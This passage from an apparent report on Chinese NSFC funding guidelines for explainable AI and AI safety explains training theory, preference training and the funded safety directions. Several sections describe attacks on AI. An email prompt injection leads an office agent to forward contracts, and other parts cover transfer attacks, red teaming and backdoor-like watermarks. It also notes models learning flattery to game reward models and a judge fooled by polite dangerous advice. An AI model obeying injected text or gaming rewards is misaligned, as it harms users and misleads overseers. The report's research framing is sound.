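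Few of the directions mention explainability or robustness. In the English translation of the 2025 guideline, "explainable" or a closely related word appears in four of the 17 directions, and "robustness" appears only in the line about geometric grids for engineers. In the Chinese text for 2026, explainability appears in one of the 11 directions, on scientific imaging, and robustness in another, on models that simulate the physical world. Most of the remaining directions are about applying AI in science and engineering or building better large models, and a few are about the theory of how networks learn.

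### The 2025 directions

The NSFC cut the list for cultivation projects from eleven directions to five. Under "basic theory of deep learning", it asked for research on four phenomena that occur while a network trains: grokking, the edge of stability, loss spikes and condensation. It also asked how such phenomena affect the finished network, including its ability to detect inputs unlike its training data. Little else in the 2025 theory directions relates to the old security direction.

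A separate direction covered the fundamental problems of large models, including length generalisation, the ability to solve longer problems than those seen in training. For example, a model that has learned to add five-digit numbers may fail on ten-digit ones because it has not learned a general method of addition. The NSFC listed this as a question about reasoning ability, but it also matters for trust, since a user who tries only short sums would not discover the failure.

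Among the key support projects for 2025, the NSFC put "inference methods that integrate logic and deep learning" first (推理 can mean "inference" or "reasoning", and "reasoning" is probably the better translation here). The equivalent direction in 2024 covered rules and knowledge in general, while the 2025 version is mostly about proving theorems automatically to make AI systems more reliable.

In this approach, a neural network proposes a proof in a formal language, and a proof checker, which is an ordinary computer program, verifies every step. If any step is invalid, the checker rejects the proof. Users can therefore rely on a proof that passes, even if the network is unreliable and they don't understand how it works. The NSFC also wanted large databases of formal mathematics and better machine translation, presumably from mathematicians' prose into the formal language.

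The weak point of a formal proof is the translation of the requirement into formal language. If engineers prove that a car's braking software always stops the car before it hits an obstacle, but the formal version of that requirement leaves out wet roads, the proof can be correct and the car can still crash. Most of what people ask of a chatbot has no formal version.

Only one key support direction had "explainable" in its title, and it was about chemistry. Applicants had to combine deep learning with physical models to work out networks of chemical reactions. Suppose a raw material turns into a useful product at a rate of 7 units an hour and into waste at a rate of 3. The yield is 7 / (7 + 3) = 70%. An ordinary neural network trained on the factory's records might predict the 70% just as well, but a chemist who knows the two rates can also see that slowing the waste reaction to 1 unit an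 hour would raise the yield to 7/8, or 87.5%.

The chemist gets an explanation of the reaction, but the part of the model that estimated the two rates may be as opaque as any other network. The direction on rare diseases was closer to what people usually mean by explainability, because the NSFC wanted large models that give explainable diagnoses, which a doctor could presumably check.

One of the integration projects was for a general-purpose large model that separates memory from reasoning. An ordinary language model stores facts and reasoning in the same weights. If a country changes its capital, engineers cannot simply find and replace the old fact, and retraining may disturb other things the model has learned. With a separate memory, they could edit the entry. They could also see which entries the model used for an answer, which would make the model more explainable.

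The NSFC's own reasons seem to have been mostly about efficiency. It wanted the memory to be compressible, distributed and arranged in layers, and it wanted training methods that use storage and computing efficiently. The winning team has to train a model with at least 7 billion weights from scratch on at least a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and explain why training a model only to predict the next token works so well.

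### The 2026 directions

The NSFC dropped cultivation projects in its 2026 guideline. It listed seven directions for about five key support grants and four directions for about four integration grants.

Five of the seven key support directions are scientific. They cover imaging at extreme scales, quantum systems with many particles, enzymes and other biological parts that survive harsh conditions, generative models that obey physical constraints, and stellarators, which are fusion reactors with twisted magnetic coils. The NSFC wants the generative models to satisfy conservation laws strictly, which adding a penalty to the loss does not guarantee. For a reaction with two products, a simple way to do this is to have the network predict only the share $s$ of the mass that goes to the first product. The program then outputs $sM$ and $(1-s)M$, where $M$ is the starting mass, so the total is correct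 even if the prediction of $s$ is not.

The direction on symmetry applies the same idea to images. A tumour is still a tumour when the slide is upside down, but an ordinary network has to learn that from examples and may learn it badly. The NSFC wants network components that handle rotations, reflections and similar changes by design. These would protect a model from a kind of failure that adversarial training for faint noise does not cover. The target, though, is for the new components to outperform the originals with about the same number of weights.

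The remaining key support direction is for a platform where AI agents collect, clean and generate training data for other models. Its pipelines must run successfully at least 97% of the time. The guideline covers quality control but does not mention deliberate poisoning, which could be harder to notice if no person looks at the data. In 2024 the same plan still funded research on poisoned data.

The integration direction on training dynamics has four parts. The team must explain scaling laws by studying settings such as the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the weights), and turn the results into advice for engineers. It must find out what causes loss spikes and what makes a network tend to memorise rather than reason. It must explain why at least three popular training algorithms differ in speed. It must also design a new kind of network that outperforms the standard design for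 language models after training on at least 30 billion tokens. The theories of scaling laws and loss spikes must hold for models with at least a billion weights.

The NSFC included a cultivation direction on training dynamics in the plan's first round, and in 2026 it moved the subject to the largest grants.

### The world model

The 2026 direction nearest to AI safety is to build a "world model", which predicts how its surroundings will change and what effects its own actions will have. The NSFC wants the model to generate interactive video for at least 180 seconds at a stretch while breaking key physical constraints, such as conservation of energy, no more than 5% of the time. The team must then connect it to a robot or other embodied agent that uses it to plan. *Anquan* appears twice in the guideline, both times in this direction, in the phrase "safe decisions" (安全决策). The surrounding text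 is about risk and rare events, so the word means safety here.

The team has to develop ways to assess uncertainty. One common method is to train several models on the same task and compare their predictions. In *AI-Driven Creation of a New Paradigm for Scientific Research*, the applied mathematician Weinan E (2024) describes its use in simulating atoms. Where the predictions differ by more than a set amount, the computer runs a computationally demanding quantum calculation and adds the result to the training data. A robot could similarly slow down when its models' predictions differ.

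The direction also covers planning under a limit on risk. In its usual form, the robot looks for the plan $\pi$ with the highest expected reward $R$ among those whose probability of harm is at most $\delta$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(\pi)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{harm} \mid \pi) \le \delta$$

If a robot can cross a ward in 10 seconds with a 3% chance of bumping into a patient, or in 14 seconds with a 0.5% chance, a limit of 1% makes it take the slower route. But these probabilities come from the world model. The uncertainty estimates matter because if the model is wrong about how patients move, the robot can hurt people even when its calculated risk is within the limit.

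The NSFC sets no value for $\delta$. Its target is a success rate of at least 85% on three or more kinds of task, such as handling objects and navigation. Under this measure, a dropped cup and an injured patient count as the same kind of failure. Still, the direction returns to two subjects from the 2022 security direction, unfamiliar data and causal reasoning, and applies them to a machine that can do physical damage.

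The other two integration directions are for a pathology model and for AI that helps design aircraft and rocket engines. The pathology team has to use data from at least 500,000 patients and validate its model in at least 100 medical institutions. Unlike the rare disease model of 2025, the pathology model does not have to be explainable.

### Why the small grants ended

The NSFC gave no reason in the guideline for dropping cultivation projects, but the plan's age may explain it. Under the NSFC's 2015 regulations, a major research plan normally lasts eight years. About halfway through, experts evaluate the plan, including its approach to integration, and the NSFC then approves the next stage. An older plan would naturally move from exploratory cultivation projects to integration projects, which concentrate money on the most promising results of earlier grants.

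Every grant from the explainable AI plan's 2026 round ends on 31 December 2029, which matches an eight-year plan starting in 2022. To meet that date, the NSFC shortened key support grants from four years to three. NYU Shanghai gives details of four other research plans with calls in 2026, on subjects from quantum measurement to intelligent software, and all four kept their cultivation projects and four-year key support grants.

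The security direction disappeared a year earlier, when the plan still had cultivation projects, so the plan's age does not explain its absence. Under the regulations, the plan's steering group of seven to nine experts proposes each year's directions and the NSFC writes the guideline from those proposals, so the steering group probably made the choice. A few scientists who cared more about other subjects could have caused the change without a policy decision.

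The NSFC published the last two guidelines in January, so one for 2027 would not normally appear before January 2027. There may be no 2027 round, because even three-year grants from it would run to the end of 2030, a year beyond the usual life of a plan. A successor plan would have to compete with ideas from other fields. The interdisciplinary department's call for new plans starting in 2028 closed on 31 August 2026.

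### Grokking and condensation

Under the NSFC's theory directions, an account of training is one way to explain deep learning. This is more feasible than the term "black box" suggests. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers can record every weight and every adjustment while a network trains. Training is still hard to explain because so many things interact.

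Grokking is a delayed jump from memorising to understanding. Suppose a network learns addition on a clock with 97 hours, where 90 + 10 = 3, and sees half of the 9,409 possible sums. It soon gets all of those right and most of the others wrong, because it has memorised the answers. If training continues for long enough, the network may quite suddenly start to get the unseen sums right as well. Its score on the training sums was already perfect, so it can't be used to predict the change. Testing a model for a dangerous ability partway through training has a similar problem, because the ability could appear later.

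Condensation is a tendency of neurons in the same layer to form groups that do the same job. Many networks use neurons that apply the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. If one neuron responds to $2x$ and another to $x$, they are copies of each other at different volumes, and a single neuron can replace both:

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 7\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

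Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, trained a network with 100 such neurons to reproduce a curve made of four ReLU pieces. The active neurons gathered into a few groups, and the number of groups grew during training. A wide network can therefore behave like a much narrower one that becomes more complex only when the data require it. This may partly explain why networks with far more weights than training examples do not simply memorise them. In an 18-layer image classifier, however, Xu and colleagues found clear condensation in the last convolutional layer but much less in the first.

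Whether neurons condense depends heavily on the network's initial weights. Large weights barely change during training, but small ones have to change a lot, and the neurons then tend to form groups.

The overview, by mathematicians at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes an experiment that connects this to reasoning. The researchers defined four functions that each add or subtract a number, which gave 16 ordered pairs. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 14 of the pairs and kept back "3 then 4" and "4 then 3". If function 3 adds 1 and function 4 subtracts 8, for example, a network that has learned both functions should turn 20 into 13 in either order, even though it was not trained on either pair.

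With the largest starting weights, the network only memorised its training data. With smaller weights, it could apply familiar pairs to new numbers but failed on the two unseen pairs. With even smaller weights, it gave the same answer for both orders, as it should, but the answer was wrong. It got everything right only with the smallest weights. Condensation became stronger as the starting weights got smaller.

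The networks all learned from the same examples, but some learned rules while others memorised answers. The NSFC's 2026 question about what makes a network tend towards memory or reasoning concerns this kind of result. The result doesn't prove that condensation produces reasoning, because the starting weights could be responsible for both, and adding and subtracting is very different from what a chatbot does.

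### The edge of stability

Gradient descent, the basic method of training, measures the slope of the loss at the current weights and takes a step downhill. The length of the step is the slope times a number $\eta$, the step size. If $\eta$ is too large for the curvature of the loss, each step overshoots the minimum and lands at a higher loss on the other side.

The exact limit is easy to derive for one weight, $\theta$, and a valley shaped like a parabola:

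$$L(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$$

The number $a$ is the curvature, and a larger $a$ means a narrower valley. The slope at $\theta$ is $a\theta$, so one step gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta a\theta = (1 - \eta a)\,\theta$$

Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta a$. The distance shrinks only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, which for a positive step size and curvature means $\eta a < 2$, or

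$$a < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

In this example, the curvature is 20 and the starting distance is 1. With a step size of 0.09, the limit is about 22.2, so training is stable, and the factor is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. With a step size of 0.11, the limit falls to about 18.2, and the factor is 1 − 2.2 = −1.2.

| Steps taken | Position with η = 0.09 | Position with η = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −1.20 |
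| 2 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 3 | −0.51 | −1.73 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.19 |

A real network has a different curvature in every direction, and the weights swing ever more widely if the curvature in even one direction is above the limit. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that gradient descent reaches this limit. They trained a small network on 5,000 photos with a step size of 0.01, for which the limit is 2/0.01 = 200. The largest curvature rose until it reached 200. The weights began to swing back and forth, and about 215 steps later the loss jumped. The loss then kept falling, unevenly, while the curvature stayed at the limit or just above it, even though the theory of parabolas predicts that training should fail there.

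In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the step size after 6,000 steps, which raised the limit on curvature from 200 to 300. The curvature immediately started to climb again and stopped only when training was back at the edge. So the step size limits how sharply curved the solution can be, as well as setting the speed of training.

Cohen and colleagues could not explain why the curvature keeps rising. Their result applies to training that uses all the data at every step. Engineers normally use small random batches, and the curvature then does not settle at any particular value.

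### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sudden, temporary surge in the loss, and in a large training run it can waste days of computing. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces many of these spikes to the same kind of stability limit. The group is also based largely at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and had NSFC support.

Adam is a widely used algorithm for training Transformers. It adapts the step to each weight by dividing it by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of the squared slope $g^2$:

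$$v_{\text{new}} = \beta_2 v + (1 - \beta_2)\,g^2$$

As training goes well, the slopes shrink, so $v$ shrinks too and the effective step $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ grows until it passes the limit. For a parabola with a curvature of 1, the limit for plain gradient descent is 2. Adam also averages the slopes, usually keeping 90% of the old average at each step, which raises the limit to 2 × 1.9/0.1 = 38. Bai and colleagues tried many step sizes, and each time the loss spiked when $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ reached about 38.

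Adam should correct itself once steeper slopes raise $v$, because a larger $v$ shortens the steps. But $v$ rises only when $g^2$ is larger than $v$. Until then $v$ keeps shrinking, however fast the slopes are growing. In one run, training crossed the limit at step 782, and $v$ did not start to rise until step 845. When the researchers used a much smaller $\beta_2$, so that $v$ depended mostly on recent slopes, they saw small oscillations and no spike.

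They then tested this on more realistic networks. A Transformer with about 10 million weights had seven spikes in training, and each matched a period when the curvature along the gradient stayed above the limit for at least three steps in a row. In a language model with 187 million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, lowering $\beta_2$ made spikes less frequent.

The explanation is good in that it lets engineers predict when a spike will come and know what to change. The proof covers only the parabola, though, and measuring curvature takes a lot of computation for models with much more than 200 million weights. The NSFC's 2026 threshold of a billion weights is at least five times the size of the largest model in the study. Bai and colleagues note that many developers of large language models already follow the practical advice to use a lower $\beta_2$, so the theory mainly explains why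 that setting works.

### What the plan is for

The two guidelines can be read as a programme for more capable AI and for AI in science. A summary of the 2025 guideline by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology lists generative large models, brain-inspired AI, and applications in physics, biology, health and materials, and doesn't mention safety or security. E, who has built AI tools for simulating molecules, calls AI for science an "important component" of the plan.

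E's article also helps explain why the plan combines chemistry with the theory of neural networks. To a mathematician, classifying a photo and calculating the forces between atoms both involve approximating a function of many variables. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 variables. Older methods break down as the number of variables grows, but neural networks often do not, and a theory of why would be useful in every science with the same problem. On this view, the theory of deep learning belongs in the plan even without concerns about what AI might do.

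The numerical targets support this reading, because nearly all of them are for performance, scale or coverage. The plan's aim of supporting China's position in international competition does too, but it isn't evidence of a recent shift. The English translations change from a "leading" position in 2023 to a "dominant" one in 2025, but the Chinese guidelines for 2022 and 2026 both use 主导地位. The interest in science isn't new either, since Georgetown's summary of the 2023 guideline already described applications in medicine, biology and physics as prominent.

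The plan is arguably safety research in part, because nobody can vouch for a system without knowing how training produced it. Simon and colleagues give safety as one of three reasons to want a theory of deep learning, alongside science and engineering. They argue that governments will probably have to regulate AI and will find it hard to regulate something nobody can describe clearly. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and proposes watching for the internal structures behind deception or hacking as they form, so that developers can step in before a model can do either.

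*You Are What You Eat* (2025) makes the argument most directly for alignment. Developers mostly align a model by choosing what it learns from, such as examples of good answers. The data shape structures inside the model, and those structures determine how it behaves in new situations, so someone who controls only the data needs to understand both steps. The experiment with pairs of functions is a small-scale example of this problem. A language model trained on thousands of examples of refusing to help with crimes might have learned a general rule or memorised what those requests look like, and testing it on similar requests would not show which.

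This is a good reason to fund the theory, but the theory may not provide what safety needs. Simon and colleagues expect it to describe averages over a whole network and to predict typical behaviour rather than the worst case. Such a theory can help an engineer avoid loss spikes, but someone who fears that a model will do something disastrous once in a million conversations needs to know about the worst case. *You Are What You Eat* considers the objections that a deep understanding of generalisation may be unnecessary for alignment, or unattainable.

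The guidelines better support the reading that the NSFC's aims are capability and science. Neither guideline gives safety as a reason for studying training. A team could meet every target in the 2026 direction on training dynamics, from the advice on learning rates to the new network design, without checking whether a model deceives its users or helps them do harm.

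## The 2024 special calls on generative AI and AI governance

On 15 November 2024, the NSFC's information sciences department announced a special call that included a group of directions on "AI governance and safety". Ten weeks later, the explainable AI plan's guideline came out without a security direction. The department had already included alignment in a smaller call on generative AI, which took applications in January 2024. Both calls use 对齐 ("alignment") to mean alignment with human values, whereas the plan's 2024 guideline used it to mean matching captions to pictures.

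The NSFC may have moved the subject from one programme to the other. But different departments run the two programmes, and a special call has only one round, so it would have been a short-lived replacement.

### Six small grants on generative AI

The NSFC's guideline for the January call describes generative AI as a possible route to artificial general intelligence. It lists obstacles including the high cost of computing, the safety of what models generate and the difficulty of evaluating it automatically. One of the call's six research directions is aligning large models with values and safety, and another is automatic evaluation. The rest cover the emergence of new abilities, network designs, efficient training, and models for fields such as finance and medicine.

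The department planned six one-year grants of 500,000 yuan, probably one per direction, though it did not commit to this in the guideline. It accepted applications for five days and set the starting date at 1 March, 39 days after the deadline. Hong Kong Baptist University invited its staff to apply through its Shenzhen institute. It asked for ethics approval requests by 5 January and warned that approval usually takes 25 working days, which would have run past the NSFC's deadline. An alignment team might well need such approval if it pays people to read disturbing answers from a model.

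The NSFC describes the alignment direction in one sentence. It wants techniques that fit human value preferences, work in unfamiliar situations, withstand attacks, train stably, and make models both harmless and effective. It also wants "alignment and surpassing" (对齐和超越) in safety ethics and reasoning. Chinese engineers sometimes use 对齐 to mean catching up with a competitor, so the phrase may mean that models should match and then exceed people, or perhaps other models, in both areas.

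### Training a model on human preferences

The usual way to align a language model with human preferences starts with pairs of answers. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the chosen answer a higher score. The standard formula turns the difference between the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

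If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 88% of people will choose A. If more than 12% choose B, training narrows the gap between the two scores.

The language model then writes answers of its own, and the computer adjusts its weights so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. A penalty keeps it close to the original model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

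Here $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer, $\pi_0$ the original model and $\pi$ the new one. The KL term measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this change. The best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

For example, a user asks how to open a neighbour's locked door. The original model gives instructions 90% of the time and refuses 10%. The reward model scores the instructions −1 and the refusal 1.

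| Value of β | Chance that the new model declines |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 0.5 | 86% |
| 0.25 | 99.7% |

A small $\beta$ looks safer here, but it also makes it easier for the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. People often prefer answers that are long, confident or flattering, so a model trained hard to score well may learn to flatter, which raises its scores but makes its answers worse.

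This type of training can also be unstable because the reward model was trained on the original model's answers and becomes less accurate as the new model's answers change. A popular alternative, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of answers. This is possible because the best solution determines the scores up to a constant. The method is simpler and usually more stable, but it depends on the same human choices.

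A team funded under the January call would therefore have to collect preferences, train a model on them, and repeat the training several times to see if the result is stable. To test generalisation, the team could, for example, leave all questions about fraud out of training and see whether a model that has learned to refuse help with theft also refuses help with fraud. It would then have to attack the model and measure how much of its good behaviour remains.

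The guideline does not specify whose values count. This matters because preference training can exaggerate a majority. If 70% of people prefer one answer and 30% another, the reward model learns a gap of about 0.85 between them. With $\beta$ at 0.25, a model that initially gave each answer half the time will give the majority's answer 97% of the time after training. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services settle part of the question by requiring providers to uphold "core socialist values", so some of what a Chinese team calls alignment may be legal compliance.

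### Judging answers automatically

The NSFC's direction on automatic evaluation lists six qualities: factual accuracy, usefulness, logic, harmlessness, following instructions and handling long documents. A team has to write a standard for each and build a set of test questions. For harmlessness, it would decide what counts as harm, ask people to label a sample of answers, and train or instruct another model to judge answers. It would then compare the model's judgments with the human labels.

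Even a good judge can give a misleading total. Say a model writes 1,000 answers and 20 of them are harmful. The judge catches 18 of those and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 harmless ones. It reports 67 harmful answers, or 6.7%, when the true rate is 2%. A team that knows how often the judge catches harmful answers (90%) and wrongly flags harmless ones (5%) can correct the figure:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{0.067 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} = 0.02$$

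The correction fails if the judge's error rates change from one model to the next. A newer model might give dangerous advice in a polite, careful tone that the judge has learned to associate with safe answers.

A chatbot trained only on a harmlessness score would refuse almost every request, because refusing is harmless. It is therefore sensible to measure usefulness as well.

### The second call's three safety directions

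The second call, "frontier exploration of data science and AI", was much larger. The NSFC planned 10 to 15 two-year grants, each four to six times the size of the January ones. In the call's guideline, it describes Chinese basic research on AI as short of major original results, warns against competing blindly on computing power, and lists incomplete rules for governance and safety among the problems.

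Of the twelve directions, four are on data, five on generative AI and three on "AI governance and safety". The Chinese word translated here as "safety", *anquan*, can also mean "security". The introduction to NYU Shanghai's *2024 NSFC Special Program “Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence”* (2024) describes the aim as governance and safety research, while the list of directions calls the same group "Governance and Security".

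The term "governance" is also imprecise, since all three directions are technical. None would cover a legal study of how a regulator should license large models.

Some directions outside the group are also relevant to safety. One data direction covers reliable datasets that would make large models state fewer falsehoods. One generative AI direction includes methods for measuring the limits of a model's knowledge. Another covers models with personalities that can sense and regulate the emotions of individuals and groups. The NSFC suggests testing these models in psychological counselling, where they could help people. But a model that can improve a crowd's mood can probably also worsen or exploit it, and the direction does not mention safeguards.

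### Testing agents

The first safety direction is evaluating how far people can trust AI agents, which are models that can take actions such as sending emails or operating a machine. The NSFC wants teams to study the risks that arise when a single agent perceives and plans, and when several agents work together.

A team would begin by listing what can go wrong at each stage. For example, an AI office assistant that reads email might open a message with hidden instructions to forward the user's contracts to a stranger. If the assistant treats that data as an order, it has failed at perception. The failure spreads if it passes the order to a second agent that accepts orders from it without checking them.

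Next, the team has to put numbers on the risks. Tests of single answers can be badly misleading for an agent, because small risks add up over a long task. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a harmful mistake at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake in 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

This is a good reason for what the guideline calls "full-cycle" evaluation, which follows an agent through the whole task.

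The direction also includes transfer attacks for settings with limited resources. An attacker often cannot see the target's weights and can make only a few attempts. They can design an attack on their own model and then try it on the target, because models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses. Even a low success rate can be enough, since an attacker who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of transferring, has an 89% chance of at least one success.

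The team then has to sort the failures into types, look for their causes and build an evaluation that others can extend. The NSFC wants this evaluation to use "human-like cognitive standards", which could mean judging an agent's perception and planning roughly as one would judge a person's.

Judging by its vocabulary, the direction is mainly about security. It includes risks in planning, so a team could use it to study agents that do damage without any attacker, though applicants are not asked to do so.

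### "Intrinsic safety" and copyright

The second safety direction is the "intrinsic safety and controllability" (内在安全可控) of models. It covers finding out why models are fragile, protecting their owners' copyright, and detecting abnormal behaviour.

For the first, the NSFC names two ways to expose a model's weaknesses. One is to reverse-engineer neurons. A researcher picks a neuron in an image classifier, starts with a random picture, and has a computer adjust the pixels to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. If stripes appear, the neuron probably responds to stripes. The researcher can then switch the neuron off and see which answers change. With a language model, it is easier to search a large collection of text for the passages that activate the neuron most. The results can be hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Still, reverse-engineering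 neurons is closer to understanding a trained model's inner workings than any direction in the first three rounds of the explainable AI plan.

The other is frequency analysis, which splits an image into gradual and rapid changes. A row of pixels with the values 10, 12, 10, 12 is a flat grey of 11 plus a rapid flicker of 1 up and down. A person sees only the grey, but a network may rely on the flicker. If accuracy drops sharply when researchers filter out such flickers, the model was relying on patterns that an attacker could change without anyone noticing.

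The copyright work is for owners who suspect that somebody has stolen their model but can only send questions to the suspected copy and read its answers. The NSFC wants watermarks and fingerprints for this case. To add a watermark, the owner trains the model to give odd answers to a few secret questions. For example, the owner of a classifier with ten categories might choose 20 strange pictures and give each an arbitrary label. An unrelated model would match each label about one time in ten, and its chance of matching at least 10 of the 20 is about 1 in 140,000. The owner therefore has strong evidence even if the thief's changes have erased half the watermark.

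A fingerprint requires no special training. The owner looks for quirks that the model already has, such as unusual mistakes, and checks whether the suspect model shares them. Fingerprints can point to the wrong party, because two companies can legally build on the same open model, and their models will share many of its quirks.

A watermark of this kind is technically a backdoor planted by the model's owner. Methods that remove backdoors may therefore remove watermarks too, and research on watermarks that survive these methods could help someone plant a backdoor that also survives them. Anyone who buys a watermarked model also has to trust that the secret questions used to prove ownership don't trigger harmful behaviour.

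The guideline oddly places copyright beside robustness under "intrinsic safety". A watermark protects a model's developer from theft, but it doesn't make the model harder to fool or less likely to give dangerous advice. The combination has some merit, since a thief may strip out a model's safeguards, and tracing a harmful copy to its source helps investigators. But the guideline lets applicants cover only part of a direction, so a team could win a grant for intrinsic safety and spend all of it on proving who owns a model.

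The remaining job is to detect and correct abnormal behaviour when people use a large model. The guideline could mean the model's behaviour or the users'. In either case, a team would record many normal conversations, measure some features of each, and flag new conversations that are too far from the normal pattern. With two features, $x$ and $y$, each scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a common measure of distance is

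$$d^2 = \frac{x^2 - 2\rho xy + y^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Say the features are the activity of two groups of neurons that normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. When both readings are 2, $d^2$ is about 4, which is unremarkable. When one is 1 and the other is −1, $d^2$ is 20, although each reading is quite ordinary by itself. The system could then hold back the answer, generate another, or push the activity back towards its usual pattern.

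Such a detector finds what is rare, which is not always harmful. A poet's request may look more unusual than a scammer's. And if a model flatters everybody, the detector will treat flattery as normal and never flag it.

### Generated content, red teams and fairness

The third safety direction combines identifying AI-generated content with aligning models. According to the NSFC, current identification methods are not robust and there are too few alignment methods.

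A team working on identification would collect real and generated material, train a classifier to tell them apart, and test it on material from generators not used in training. The last step is the hard one because a detector often learns the traces of one image generator, and those traces disappear when the next version comes out. The guideline therefore emphasises methods that work across different settings.

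It mentions watermarks only for protecting models, but developers can also put them in text. In a simple version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves that are equally common in ordinary writing, and the model slightly favours words from one half. The detector counts the favoured words, $g$, among all $n$ words and calculates

$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n/4}}$$

In a text of 200 words, ordinary writing should contain about 100 favoured words. If there are 130, $z$ is about 4.2, and the chance of such a high count in ordinary writing is less than 1 in 50,000. If somebody replaces half the words at random, the expected count falls to 115 and $z$ to 2.1. About one in 50 ordinary texts would reach that count, which is far too many for a teacher to accuse a student on that evidence. A watermark also cannot identify text from a model whose developer has not added one.

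The alignment part of the direction covers the principles of safety alignment, red teaming, and alignment with values and ethics. In red teaming, people or other models try to provoke harmful behavior from a model before its public release. The team decides which kinds of harm to look for, tries many approaches, and records which ones work. The developers then turn the failures into training examples, often pairs of answers in which the safe one is marked as better, and the red team tests the model again.

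A red team can prove that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. If 3,000 attempts drawn at random from a collection all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 attempts of that kind would succeed. But real attackers don't choose attempts at random; they keep changing the ones that nearly worked.

The direction also covers testing generated content for fairness and correcting any bias found. A team might ask a model for 1,000 job references for men and 1,000 for women with identical careers, changing only the names. If the model describes 400 of the men and 250 of the women as leaders, the team has a gap of 15 percentage points to correct. It could balance the training data or add preference pairs that favour equal treatment. It would then repeat the test with new careers and names, because the model may have learned to treat only the test cases equally.

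Equality is the right target only in some cases. Two people with the same career should get the same reference letter. But if a user asks for a hundred pictures of workers in a job done mostly by women, it would be inaccurate to show men in half of them, and showing only women would reinforce a stereotype. The NSFC does not define fairness here either, so the team chooses the target.

### Conditions and results

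Applicants to both calls needed a senior title and experience in basic research. The second call also required applications to cover tests on Chinese hardware and software and include a plan for releasing algorithms and models as open source. The January call had mentioned Chinese hardware only in the research direction on efficient training.

The NSFC presents both requirements as ways to strengthen Chinese AI, but they also affect safety research. To run a model on less powerful chips, engineers often store its weights less precisely, which can weaken its refusals. Testing an aligned model on the hardware people will actually use can show whether its refusals still work. Open release lets outsiders check a team's results, but it also lets anyone retrain an aligned model to remove its refusals, or study a published detector to evade it. The guideline does not discuss this conflict and requires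 only a plan, so a team could presumably release its test questions and keep its attacks private.

Anyone who had won an NSFC grant of at least 2 million yuan in 2024 could not lead a project under the second call. Applicants who already had related state projects had to explain how the new one differed. The NSFC encouraged universities and institutes to apply together with companies. This could especially help work on alignment, because companies have the computing power and the records of real conversations that most professors lack.

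The projects from the January call ended on 28 February 2025, so their final reports were due by the end of that April. One year is short for alignment work because a team has to collect preferences before it can train a model. Projects from the second call run until 31 December 2026, and their final reports are due by about 1 March 2027. No list of the second call's funded projects is easy to find online, and papers that acknowledge the grants may be the first public evidence of who won them.

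### Later special calls

No known special call from 2025 or 2026 followed up the three safety directions, although the NSFC issues many such calls and a small one could easily go unnoticed. The later calls that mention AI mostly treat it as a tool for other sciences or as a problem for managers and economists.

The NSFC's *2025年度国家自然科学基金专项项目“材料科学模型驱动基础理论创新与前沿材料发现新方法”申请指南* (2025) is an example of a call that treats AI as a tool. The engineering and materials department asks for explainable algorithms that incorporate knowledge of materials, and for agents that read the literature, extract data, draw up research plans and design new materials by themselves. The 2024 safety direction was meant to test agents of this kind.

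The management sciences department offered about five grants on generative AI in business, for projects starting in January 2025. The research directions include accounting, product development and marketing. Under accounting, the NSFC asks how generative AI affects the ability of regulators and auditors to spot and prevent risks, which concerns oversight of companies' accounts rather than of AI.

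A special call on managing "complex human-machine systems" closed in March 2026. According to NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Specialized Project on "Management of Complex Human-Machine Systems"* (2026), it aims to support a theory of managing complex systems in the age of AI. Gao, Guo and colleagues discussed a similar theme in the NSFC's journal in 2023, in a paper based on one of the agency's forums. They argue that managing systems in which people, machines and networks are closely connected at different scales will take both new theory and new technology. The call could cover safety, for example when a hospital's staff and software rely on each other's decisions, but its published summary does not list research directions.

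NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Department of Management Sciences Emergency Management Project Phase II* (2026) describes a June 2026 call on AI's effects on the economy and society. Despite their name, "emergency management" grants are for urgent policy questions in general. The call's sub-topics include governance, global cooperation, employment, education, healthcare and AI's effect on research. Its title mentions policy responses, so a team working on governance would be expected to recommend government action. A doctorate is enough to apply, and the grants do not count towards senior researchers' limit of two concurrent NSFC grants. Applications closed on 3 July 2026.

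## Major, key and general grants in information science

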